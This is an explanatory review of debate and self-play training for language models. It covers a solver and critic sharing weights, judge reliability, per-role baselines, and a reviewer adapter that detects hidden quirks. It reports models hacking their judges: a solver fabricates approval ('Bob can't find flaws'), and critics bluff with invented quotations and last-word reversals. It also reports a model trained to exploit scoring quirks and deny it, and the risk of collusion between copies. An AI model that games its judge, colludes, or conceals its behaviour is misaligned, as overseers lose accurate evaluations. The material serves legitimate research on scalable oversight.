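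$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \left.\frac{\partial V}{\partial a}\right|_{a=b=\theta} - \left.\frac{\partial V}{\partial b}\right|_{a=b=\theta}$$

The first term makes solutions more convincing to the judge, and the second makes objections more convincing. A critic that lets a bad solution through raises $V$ and so lowers its own reward.

Irving and colleagues warn that rewarding both copies when both are honest would bring collusion back. Nobody has an independent definition of honesty to put into the reward, so the copies could earn it by telling lies that agree with each other.

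### What the theory promises

Irving and colleagues support the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require. Suppose the judge is a fast program $H$ that reads a question $q$, a solution $x$ and an objection $y$, and returns 1 if it accepts the solution. The solver can win if

$$\exists x\;\forall y\;\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

In words, some solution survives every possible objection. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, perfect play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long they take. Without a critic, the same judge could only check solutions it could verify directly.

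Counting primes shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. Suppose the solver claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. It has to split the seven between the two halves of the range, say four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16, and at least one of these counts must be false. The critic disputes the second, so the solver splits it again and claims two primes from 13 to 16. After two more splits, the solver is left claiming that a single number, such as 15, is prime, and the judge only needs to check that 15 is 3 × 5. A range of a billion numbers would take about 30 splits.

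The critic in this example has to know which half contains the false count. If the range is too large for anyone to count the primes in either half, an honest critic cannot tell which half to challenge. The 2018 result avoids this difficulty by assuming that both sides have unlimited computing power. It also assumes perfect play. Irving and colleagues say that real systems will not reach all of PSPACE.

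Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed games in which the honest side needs only a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest side with unlimited computing power. For a computation of $T$ steps that uses $S$ units of memory, the honest side's work grows in proportion to $T \log T$, which is not much more than doing the computation once. The judge's work grows in proportion to $S \log T$, and the number of human judgements stays constant regardless of $T$. A person supervising a model that drafts contracts would read a small, fixed number of sentences, whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand. Other versions of the result allow for some randomness in human judgement.

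These results hold only if models can set out their reasoning in steps that people could check, given enough time. They also use the human answers to the basic questions as the standard of correctness, so they offer no protection against a judge whose answers are systematically wrong, such as one that believes whatever a critic states most forcefully. The results don't show that training will find the winning strategies. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both copies become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a copy that starts lying again.

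### Early experiments

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested the game on images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, identified 59.4 percent of digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won on 88.9 percent of images. A search program chose the players' moves, so no debater was trained. The players also could not lie about the pixels themselves.

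Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate copies of itself about short stories. One debater defended the right answer and the other a plausible wrong one, and each was rewarded according to the judge's confidence in its side. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Its accuracy rose by 4 percentage points over training. When Arnesen and colleagues instead trained the model to persuade the judge without an opponent, the judge did not become more accurate as the model became more persuasive.

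The judge also read two one-sided arguments together, each written without seeing the other. This closed most of the gap between debate and a single one-sided argument, so much of the benefit of debate came from hearing both sides rather than from the debaters' replies to each other. Because the program assigned the answers, the experiment could not show whether debate training improves a model's own answers.

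### One policy in both roles

Kenton and colleagues tested that in August 2026 on competition mathematics problems, with one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy playing both solver and critic in linked contexts. The judge was a smaller, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and its eight votes split the reward between the two roles. The judge could solve 66.7 percent of the held-out problems itself, slightly more than the policy could at the start, but the policy soon overtook it. The researchers used reference answers only to measure progress, not to set the reward.

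For each training problem, the program picks one turn at random. It generates the earlier turns once, samples several versions of the chosen turn, and continues each one to a verdict. Only the chosen turn updates the weights, so about half the training goes to each role. An optional third turn lets the solver rebut the critique, for the same reward as its solution.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two ways of training the solver alone, one using the same judge and the other using reference answers.

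| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Verifiable reward | 77.3% |

They express the benefit as a share of the gap between judging without a critic and having the answer key:

$$\frac{0.7474 - 0.7263}{0.7730 - 0.7263} = \frac{0.0211}{0.0467} \approx 0.45$$

Debate therefore recovered 45 percent of the gap. This figure is fragile because the gap is small and its upper end comes from a single run. It would be 37 percent if verifiable rewards had peaked one point higher, and 57 percent if one point lower. The 2-point difference between training with and without a critic is better supported because it draws on four runs with a critic and three without.

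The difference after the peak matters more. Accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued with a critic, but declined without one. Developers need reference answers to see where the peak is, and if they had those, they wouldn't need a judge. A method that stays near its peak is therefore much safer to use than one whose training has to be stopped at the right moment.

### How the judge held up

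Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient. It is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{R_a W_r - W_a R_r}{\sqrt{(R_a + R_r)(W_a + W_r)(R_a + W_a)(R_r + W_r)}}$$

Here $R$ counts right answers and $W$ wrong ones, and the subscripts $a$ and $r$ mark answers the judge accepted and rejected. The following invented figures, for 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, show why the solver's reward alone is a poor guide.

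| State of the judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Solver's average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 65 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Fooled by the solver | 69 | 28 | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| Fooled by the critic | 5 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Without a critic in training, the judge's MCC fell steadily while the solver's reward rose, as in the second row. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer.

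Without a critic, the solver learned to impersonate the other participants. Its prompt mentioned a judge and an opponent named Bob, and it began adding their supposed approval to its solutions. About 90 percent of solutions did this by 30 percent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 percent. In one puzzle, a boss drops nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The solver had to count the possible typing orders after lunch, given that letter 8 was already typed. It answered 128, ignoring the different times at which letter 9 could arrive. The correct answer is 704. Its solution included the line "The logic is sound. Bob can't find flaws," and the judge accepted the answer. Over training, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

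Late in debate training, the solver still took shortcuts but did not use these tricks. Kenton and colleagues don't have a full explanation for this, but an invented endorsement from the critic is presumably less useful when the real critic speaks next. Having the judge compare two solutions and choose the better one did not help by itself. The solver learned to exploit that judge faster than in ordinary training.

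Some of the critic's objections were good. In one problem about the smallest possible value of an expression, the solver assumed that a boundary case could occur. The critic briefly explained that the equation had only one real root there when it needed three, and the judge ruled against the solver. In another problem, the critic raised a spurious objection to a correct solution, about a special case, and the judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

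The critic's instructions had little lasting influence. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and another told it to present the strongest case against every solution. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did under either prompt. The reward also overrode the solver's instructions. Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give convincing wrong answers, but training brought it back to solving the problems correctly because that was the easier way to win.

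Persuasion may also transfer between questions more easily than skill does. Reward learned from the judge carried over to new problems better than reward learned from an answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar on every question, while mathematical techniques are more specific. If so, the solver could pick up a habit from a few questions where the judge is easy to fool, then use it everywhere.

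### Weaker judges and rebuttals

Kenton and colleagues tested how much the debate could compensate for a poor judge by turning off the judge's reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. This left the judge hardly able to solve a problem by itself. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and adding a rebuttal slowed it further. With both, the policy's accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate training with the stronger judge. The rebuttal had given no advantage in preliminary runs with the stronger judge.

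The arguments were worse than these results suggest. Facing the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the solution, claimed that the solver had misread the question, and wrote in capitals, which easily swayed the judge. The solver's rebuttal also used capitals and accusations. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics when it had both arguments, perhaps because the conflicting accounts gave it specific steps to check.

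### Playing earlier checkpoints against later ones

In self-play, a steady win rate can mean that neither role is learning or that both are improving at the same pace. To distinguish these, Kenton and colleagues saved copies of the model during training and matched solvers against critics from slightly earlier and later. Later solvers won more often against a fixed critic until about 40 percent of the way through training, and later critics improved against a fixed solver until about 25 percent. After that, neither role improved consistently, which is consistent with when accuracy levelled off.

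They saw no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues had feared. But each match paired checkpoints at most 5 percent of the training run apart. A role that slowly lost an old skill could still beat its recent opponents, so matches between distant checkpoints would be a stronger test.

### A critic that learned to cheat

A second team ran similar training in 2026, also in linked contexts, and saw the judge become much less reliable. The team used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model as both solver and critic, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge, and a limit of 768 tokens per turn. In the longer version of the game, the solver proposes an answer, the critic attacks it, the solver replies, and the critic speaks last. The solver's accuracy on held-out mathematics problems rose during training. With the Llama judge, its final accuracy was between those reached by training without a critic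 and by training on verifiable rewards.

But in the longer game, the judge's verdicts became far less accurate after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found an error. It also learned to call a solution correct in its first turn and then denounce it in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. With a stronger judge, the same Qwen model as the debaters, accuracy fell more slowly and by less.

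The team blames two features of the game. The critic earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution, so it never earned reward for honestly calling a solution correct. The critic also spoke last, so no one could expose a false claim in its final statement.

The solver could keep improving because training compares its answers with each other. Suppose half the answers to a question are right, and the judge accepts 90 percent of right answers and 75 percent of wrong ones. The average reward is 0.825, so right answers are 0.075 above it and wrong ones 0.075 below. If the critic's attacks cut acceptance to 20 and 5 percent, the average falls to 0.125 but the differences stay the same. The solver still learns to prefer right answers, though the judge now rejects most of them. Learning stops only when the attacks are so effective that right and wrong answers earn the same reward.

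These illustrative runs used one random seed, so the comparison between training methods is tentative. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and suspect that this is why the team restricted its reasoning. The team also used an easier dataset and a different judge. The judge's deterioration is still a serious warning, because Kenton and colleagues also rewarded the critic only for rejection and gave it the last word in their standard game.

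### Word limits

In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, the critic won by sheer length, so they told it to stay under 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. Peak accuracy was similar at all three limits. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold text, and occasionally dominated the exchange, but the solver's accuracy did not fall. The second team let its critic write far more, with a limit of 768 tokens, or roughly 500 to 600 words.

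Irving and colleagues had also recommended short statements, partly because they give a manipulative model less opportunity to influence a human judge. Short statements are enough in the prime-counting game, where each turn only has to name a range, but a mathematical critique can need more space. A critic may see a subtle error and be unable to explain it in 100 words, while an objection like "the solver skipped a step" always fits. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, but think debate training without such restrictions would probably lead to hacking of the judge.

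Their task also makes it harder for the judge to benefit from a good objection. The judge has to decide whether the final answer is right, but a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer. So even after the critic exposes a mistake, the judge may have to solve the problem itself. In the theoretical games, it only has to check the one step the two sides still dispute.

### How much of the benefit needs training

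Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the same question without changing any weights. For each of 28 programming, puzzle and formal proof questions, it sampled 50 solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. It then selected the outputs that did best with a weaker judge. Selecting from many samples imitates some of the pressure of training, and the group could do this for each role separately.

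Choosing solutions by the judge's verdict alone lowered accuracy on the programming questions, even though the solver won more often. Adding a critic removed this effect. Selecting the most damaging critiques was hardly better than using ordinary ones. In a follow-up analysis, it added very little in most cases, while averaging the verdict over many critiques helped a great deal. Rebuttals helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs, where letting the solver think longer worked better.

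One of the group's own examples shows that a critic can be right to reject a solution and still win with a false calculation. The solver proposed a formula for the expected number of random moves needed to visit every point of a small network, and the formula gave 6 for a centre with two branches. The critic gave the right value as 4, and the judge rejected the solution completely. The right value is 5, because the first move reaches one branch, and each later attempt to reach the other branch takes two moves and succeeds half the time.

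These results seem to conflict with those of Kenton and colleagues, whose preliminary runs with frozen critics did no better than runs without a critic. They concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver. The results may differ because a solver trained against a fixed critic can learn a trick that beats it on every question, whereas selecting among samples starts afresh on each one. Arcadia Alignment's debaters also had no private reasoning, which made its critics weaker. Comparing frozen and learning critics that start from the same model, over enough training runs, would settle whether the critic has to train too.

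In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps the judge. They did no training and had one model play solver and critic in separate contexts, with the critic free to agree with the solver. They scored the judge on a 100-point scale that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally, and compared debate with a solver arguing alone. They also examined how often the judge did its own check when it reached a correct verdict.

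| Solver and critic | Judge | Gain from debate | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

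In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. The judge endorsed 7.3 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers, and rejected right ones about as often as before. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's view without testing it. Each of the five pairings had both conditions or neither, so we can't tell from them which condition matters more. The first gain also depended on the prompt, and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler one.

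Elasky and colleagues found that in the successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94 to 99 percent of the time. Together with the results from Arcadia Alignment, this suggests that most of the immediate benefit comes from one competent second opinion. These results don't show how that opinion will change once training rewards the critic for winning.

### When the hacking moves to the critic

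A critic that earns reward only for rejection has more reason to bluff as the solver improves. Suppose the critic exposes every wrong answer, and a bluff against a right answer wins one vote in eight. When 70 percent of answers are right, the critic earns an average of 0.30 per question from true objections and about 0.09 from bluffs. When 95 percent are right, it earns 0.05 from true objections and about 0.12 from bluffs. Most of its reward then comes from bluffing, although neither the judge nor the critic has become worse.

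In the 2018 game, each copy states its own answer, so an honest critic that agrees with its opponent can give the same answer and compete to explain it better, with an even chance of winning. In the newer experiments, only the solver makes a proposal, and a critic that admits the proposal is right loses the round.

The format that Elasky and colleagues used lets both sides win when they agree, which would remove the pressure to bluff. This caused no trouble in their experiments because the debaters had nothing at stake. As a training reward, it would let the solver and critic earn more by agreeing on wrong answers that the judge accepts, the collusion that opposed rewards are meant to prevent. The second team suggests keeping the rewards opposed and either penalising the critic when the solver shows that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same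 time. No published work has tested either remedy in this kind of training.

Opposed rewards reliably give the critic an incentive to attack bad answers, but they make its attacks more truthful only if the judge votes for true objections more often than false ones. Minor complaints rarely won a majority of votes from Kenton and colleagues' standard judge. Their weakened judge and the second team's Llama judge often accepted bluffs, so the critic learned to exploit them.

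A better critic may not be enough to fix this. Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic with reference answers while keeping the solver fixed. The critic learned fairly well to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change.

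A developer without reference answers could easily miss the change from honest criticism to bluffing, because the solver's reward falls whether the critic finds more real errors or bluffs more successfully. Checking a small sample of questions with known answers would distinguish the two, provided the developer counts right answers that were rejected as well as wrong answers that were accepted.

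## Whether one set of weights can keep opposing roles apart

A critic can go wrong because the judge rewards bluffing, or possibly because the critic shares weights with the solver. If one role dominates the updates to those weights, the other may become more like it or stop contributing.

### Why opposed updates need not cancel

In debate training, one network can learn both roles even though one role gains what the other loses, because the roles write different text in different contexts. The solver writes a solution after reading a question, while the critic writes an objection after reading the question and the solution. Learning both is like learning to answer French questions in French and English questions in English. The two roles' updates would cancel out if both wrote the same text in the same context, because training would then raise and lower the probability of the same words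 by the same amount.

The roles can still affect each other, because both depend on the same weights. Let $g_S$ be the solver's gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises its reward fastest, and let $g_C$ be the critic's. A small step of size $\eta$ along the critic's gradient changes the solver's expected reward against a fixed critic by about

$$\Delta J_S \approx \eta\; g_S \cdot g_C$$

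If this product is zero, training the critic doesn't change the solver's performance. Training one role worsens the other if the product is negative and improves it if the product is positive.

Training a network in one role can also improve it in the opposing role when both need the same skill. *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (2017) gives an early example. In these games, an attacker divides its pieces into two sets and a defender destroys one set. Both players have to judge which set is more dangerous, so a single network trained to make that comparison can play either side. Similarly, a solver and a critic both need to tell whether a reasoning step is valid.

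Interference is more likely when the roles need opposite behavior and one role's updates are larger than the other's. In an invented example, a number measures how readily the model affirms a claim. The solver does better when this number is high, and the critic does better when it is low. For each role, the number is the sum of a shared part and a part that only that role uses. The table shows one update.

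| Change in | Solver pushes +1, critic −1 | Solver pushes +1, critic −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared part | 0 | +0.6 |
| Solver's own part | +1 | +1 |
| Critic's own part | −1 | −0.4 |
| Solver's total | +1 | +1.6 |
| Critic's total | −1 | +0.2 |

The relative size of the two roles' updates matters as much as their direction. If the updates are equally strong, they cancel in the part the roles share, and the roles move apart as intended. If the critic's update is weaker, the critic becomes more likely to endorse claims, even though its reward favours the opposite.

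### A separate baseline for each role

One common cause of lopsided updates is the baseline that training subtracts from each reward. *SPIRAL* introduced a correction called role-conditioned advantage estimation. It starts from the standard policy gradient for two roles that share weights:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{p \in \{0,1\}} \sum_{t \in T_p} R_p\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t, p)\right]$$

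Here $p$ is the role, $T_p$ is the set of turns that role takes, $R_p$ is its final reward, and $y_t$ is what the model writes in situation $s_t$. Subtracting a constant $b_p$ from the reward leaves the average gradient unchanged, because probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b_p \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid s, p)\big] = b_p \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid s, p) = b_p \nabla 1 = 0$$

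The choice of constant does affect how much individual updates vary. If a role's rewards have mean $\mu_p$ and variance $\sigma_p^2$, its average squared advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_p - b)^2\big] = \sigma_p^2 + (\mu_p - b)^2$$

The second term is pure noise, and it disappears when $b$ equals the role's own mean. *SPIRAL* therefore keeps a running average for each role in each game and measures each reward against it:

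$$b_p \leftarrow \alpha\, b_p + (1-\alpha) R_p, \qquad A_p = R_p - b_p$$

The constant $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes. Suppose solvers average 0.8 and critics 0.2, so a pooled baseline is 0.5. In one debate the solver gets 0.75 and the critic gets the remaining 0.25.

| Role | Reward | Advantage with pooled baseline | Advantage with own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
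| Solver | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| Critic | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.05 |

The solver did slightly worse than usual and the critic slightly better. The pooled baseline reverses the sign of both advantages, so training reinforces a weak solution and discourages a good objection. If each role's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, the pooled baseline also raises the average squared advantage from 0.01 to 0.10.

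By the derivation above, a constant baseline adds noise but no bias, although *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), which uses the same correction for social games, describes the gradients from a pooled baseline as biased. The noise can still harm training when only a few outputs are sampled. A baseline that is too low makes almost every sampled solution more likely, good or bad, while one that is too high makes almost every sampled objection less likely, which pushes the critic towards text it has rarely produced.

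*SPIRAL* used noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game, with each turn as a separate output. Its ablation run removed the correction and used no baseline. In a zero-sum game, this is equivalent to using a baseline pooled across both players, because their rewards always average zero.

| Training | Length of reasoning traces | Average on reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
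| Without role baselines | From about 2,000 characters to almost none | 44% to 40% |
| With role baselines | Stable at 1,300 to 1,500 characters | 40% to 47% |

Without the correction, the model ended up writing only moves such as "bet", with no reasoning. The paper calls this thinking collapse, and reports in one passage that it happened within 100 training steps and in another that it happened after 200. The result is good evidence that poor baselines can destabilise self-play. But the ablation does not show whether the model's two players became more alike, which would be role collapse.

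The size of *SPIRAL*'s benefit is also uncertain. The paper reports that training on all three games raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 42.4 to 61.6 percent on AMC-23, a set of competition problems. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran the official code on the same base model for *STRATAGEM*, and the model's score fell from 50 to 45 percent. That drop is only two of AMC-23's 40 problems, but the rerun did not reproduce the large gain.

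Other systems also need a separate baseline for each role. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one policy to write requests that test a model's safeguards and to answer them. They say that normalising each role's advantages separately is critical for learning from opposite rewards. Kenton and colleagues sample several versions of one turn at a time, which lets training compare solutions with solutions and critiques with critiques. A continuous trace in which the objection and the solution share one advantage does not provide this comparison.

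Roles that cooperate for the same reward can have this problem too. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, point out that a program may call one role more often, or mostly on harder questions, so each role sees a different average reward. When training subtracts a pooled mean $\mu$ and divides by a pooled standard deviation $\sigma$, the average squared gradient for role $k$ scales with

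$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Suppose the averages are again 0.8 and 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the second role writes only one output in ten. The pooled mean is then 0.74 and the pooled variance is 0.0424. The factor is about 0.3 for the common role and 7.1 for the rare one. If each role has its own mean and standard deviation, the factor is 1 for both.

### Roles that go idle

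A balanced baseline doesn't guarantee that both roles contribute. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied ReMA, a system that uses one set of weights for both a planner and a worker, which take turns in the same conversation. The roles cooperate and share one reward for the final answer. During training, the worker increasingly gave blank responses or repeated the planner.

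Zhang and colleagues measured a turn's influence by blocking the model's attention to that turn and recording how much its predictions for the next turn changed. The worker's influence rose slightly at first and then fell towards zero, while the planner's grew. After 150 steps, the reward collapsed to zero.

| Average on seven mathematics benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Two roles, no training | 50.2 | 55.4 |
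| Two roles, ReMA training | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| One role, ordinary reinforcement learning | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Two roles, with the researchers' remedies | 58.4 | 62.5 |

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to how ReMA divides credit. It averages the training signal over the number of turns, so each turn has a weight of one half in a two-turn exchange and one sixth in a six-turn exchange. If both exchanges reach the right answer, training reinforces each turn of the short one three times as strongly. This favors blank replies, because they tend to end the exchange sooner.

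They also say that a short exchange with a wrong answer gets a smaller penalty than a long one. Their formula implies the opposite, because the larger weight on short exchanges magnifies penalties as well as rewards. The bias towards short exchanges should therefore come only from right answers.

The remedies are to remove the division by the number of turns, reward turns that influence later ones, and let the worker discard its earlier work and restart. With all three changes, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 62.5 percent on AMC-23. It scored 55.0 percent when the division was kept and 52.5 percent when the reward for influence was left out. The credit rule explains part of the problem without reference to shared weights.

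Roles can also go idle when each has its own weights. Feng, Zheng and colleagues trained three separate 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions by deciding whether to search, searching, and writing the answer. With a pooled baseline, the system learned never to call the search model, and average accuracy was 28.0 percent, compared with 43.8 percent with separate baselines. When the same roles shared one set of weights, accuracy was 41.5 percent with a pooled baseline and 42.5 percent with separate baselines, so the search role went idle only when the roles had separate weights.

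*When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) measured each role's share of the gradient in a system where several solvers answer a question and an aggregator combines their answers. The aggregator's share was similar whether the roles shared weights or had separate ones. The paper attributes the size of that share to the role itself and to a rule that averages the loss over each output. When roles share weights, a dominant role's updates also change the weights the other roles use, so sharing can spread the damage from that dominance without having caused it.

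Opposed rewards give each role a reason to stay active, but they do not always work either. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had one model write instructions as a challenger and follow them as a solver, in separate contexts. The solver's reward came from a learned scoring model, the challenger got a higher reward when the solver scored badly, and each role had its own baseline. In some runs the solver still learned to answer most instructions with Python code, whether or not that helped, because the scoring model rewarded it. When the solver gives nearly the same kind of answer to everything, the challenger's choice of instruction matters little.

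Kuba and colleagues fixed this by having a frozen copy of the starting model score the quality of the exchange. They added this score to both roles' rewards, so the game was no longer zero-sum. They found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. In their main experiment, which used a different scoring model, the version with the quality score won 40.6 percent of comparisons with the starting model, and the zero-sum version won 40.1 percent. The quality score therefore seems to matter mainly when the original reward is easy to exploit.

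Liu, Jiang and colleagues provide the best evidence here that opposed roles can both stay active. When they trained the testing role alone against a fixed opponent, it came to use a single tactic for 86.3 percent of its requests. In joint training, no tactic exceeded 30 percent. A role can therefore become repetitive even with no second role to interfere with it. The jointly trained models were also safer on outside benchmarks, where the success rate of harmful requests fell by an average of 36 percent. But the researchers compared a changing opponent with a fixed one and did not train two separate networks against each other, so their results do not show whether sharing weights helped or hurt.

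### Shared and separate weights compared

A few studies have trained the same roles both with shared weights and with separate weights. Feng, Zheng and colleagues did this with a solver and a verifier, which either accepts a solution or sends it back for another attempt. This setup is close to a solver and a critic, except that both roles earn the same reward. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six mathematics benchmarks.

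| Weights and baseline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared weights, pooled baseline | 56.8 | 57.8 |
| Separate weights, pooled baseline | 57.5 | 58.1 |
| Shared weights, separate baselines | 59.0 | 62.3 |
| Separate weights, separate baselines | 61.1 | 60.7 |

With separate baselines, separate weights did better in the smaller model and shared weights did better in the larger one. A larger network may have more capacity for both roles, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Changing the baseline always made a bigger difference (2.2 to 4.5 points) than changing whether the roles shared weights (0.3 to 2.1 points).

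*IterSynth* (2026) found that sharing weights helped in a system with one role that plans and another that synthesises search results. One 8-billion-parameter model trained on both roles scored 3.5 points higher on average than two such models trained on one role each. The training used worked examples without any reward, and the shared model saw twice as many kinds of example. This supports the idea that training on one role can improve performance in a related one, but it provides little evidence about roles that reinforcement learning trains towards opposing goals.

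A longer comparison, which used reinforcement learning, favoured separate weights. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trained a searcher and an answer-writer on top of Qwen3-8B, with the two roles either sharing one small set of added weights or having one set each. The shared version was slightly ahead early in training, but the separate versions overtook it and their lead kept growing. The paper suggests that sharing helps while the roles learn common skills and hurts once they need to specialise. A short experiment could therefore favour sharing even if separate weights do better with longer training.

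None of these comparisons used opposed rewards. In the cooperative cases, both roles work toward the same final answer, so the results may understate how much a solver and a critic would interfere with each other.

### Adding weights for the reviewer alone

Developers can also share most of the network and give each role a small part of its own. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) describes a planning system whose proposing, judging and editing roles share about 95 percent of the parameters. The remaining parameters let each role specialise, although updates to the shared ones can still interfere with each other.

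Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, remove one direction of interference completely. They train a reviewer in a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that is off while the model answers. Once the answer is finished, the program switches the adapter on and inserts an instruction to review it:

$$x \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q), \qquad y \sim \pi_{\theta+\phi}(\cdot \mid q, x)$$

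$\theta$ stands for the original weights, $\phi$ for the adapter, $x$ for the answer and $y$ for the review. Training changes only $\phi$, so it cannot affect how the model answers. The program also removes each review from the conversation before the next turn. Like a critic in one continuous trace, the reviewer continues in the same context as the answer, but it uses different weights.

The reviewer learns from examples rather than by competing with the solver. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared a model's responses to a neutral instruction and to one that encouraged misbehaviour, then wrote the reviews that the adapter learned to produce. The main test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in a scoring system and to deny doing so. Half the responses showed one of these quirks.

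| Reviewer | Quirky responses caught | Clean responses passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, no adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Original Llama, without the quirks | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The same model with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Adapter active only after the answer | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |

The paper compares 96 percent accuracy with a baseline near zero, but that baseline is a detection rate. Detection was 96.6 percent against a baseline of 0 percent, and overall accuracy was 96.0 percent against 50.0 percent, both very large improvements. Some reviews also identified the particular quirk, such as adding population figures whenever the model mentioned a country, though the original Llama had no access to that information.

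A second adapter, trained on the quirky model's own responses but not on topics related to this kind of cheating, also averaged 96.0 percent. The method was much worse at detecting made-up statistics unless its training included them. Dietz and colleagues suspect that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false. If so, separate weights can reveal only what a model already knows, including what it conceals.

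The last row of the table gives evidence about separation. In the standard version, the adapter is active while the model rereads the whole conversation, so the reviewer forms its own internal representation of the answer. In the restricted version, the reviewer uses the solver's representation unchanged. This restriction lowered the average by 11 points, and by 9 points for the second adapter. The reviewer seems to benefit from both reading the answer and writing about it differently from the solver. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once, and they reported the result from the best of two to four wordings of the review instruction.

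Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, used the method as a baseline and obtained a much weaker result. They trained a Qwen3-14B model to reply in French whenever a hidden trigger appeared. They then trained a reviewing adapter on the public examples from Dietz and colleagues and asked the model 100 general questions about its own behaviour, five times each.

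| Method | Questions with a matching report | Questions with a report that mentions French |
|---|---|---|
| Split Personality Training | 44 | 0 |
| Kutsyk and Zieliński's method | 90 | 85 |

The reviews contained admissions of "hidden behavioral patterns" but did not identify any, and the automatic judge accepted many of them as matches. The comparison was uneven because Kutsyk and Zieliński's own adapter learned from the data that had given the model its French habit, while the reviewing adapter saw only general examples. The reviewing adapter is also meant to judge a particular answer, and these questions did not call for an answer in French. Kutsyk and Zieliński leave a comparison under equal conditions to future work. The result still shows that a reviewer with its own weights can make vague accusations, which are no more useful than automatic approval.

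### Testing whether the roles are distinct

Different instructions make a solver and a critic sound different even when the critic adds nothing. Researchers have several better tests than comparing how the two sound, but each can miss something.

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed outside opponents | Skill that works only against the model itself | Two roles that improve but behave alike |
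| Play between checkpoints | A role that has stopped improving | Shared weaknesses that neither role exploits |
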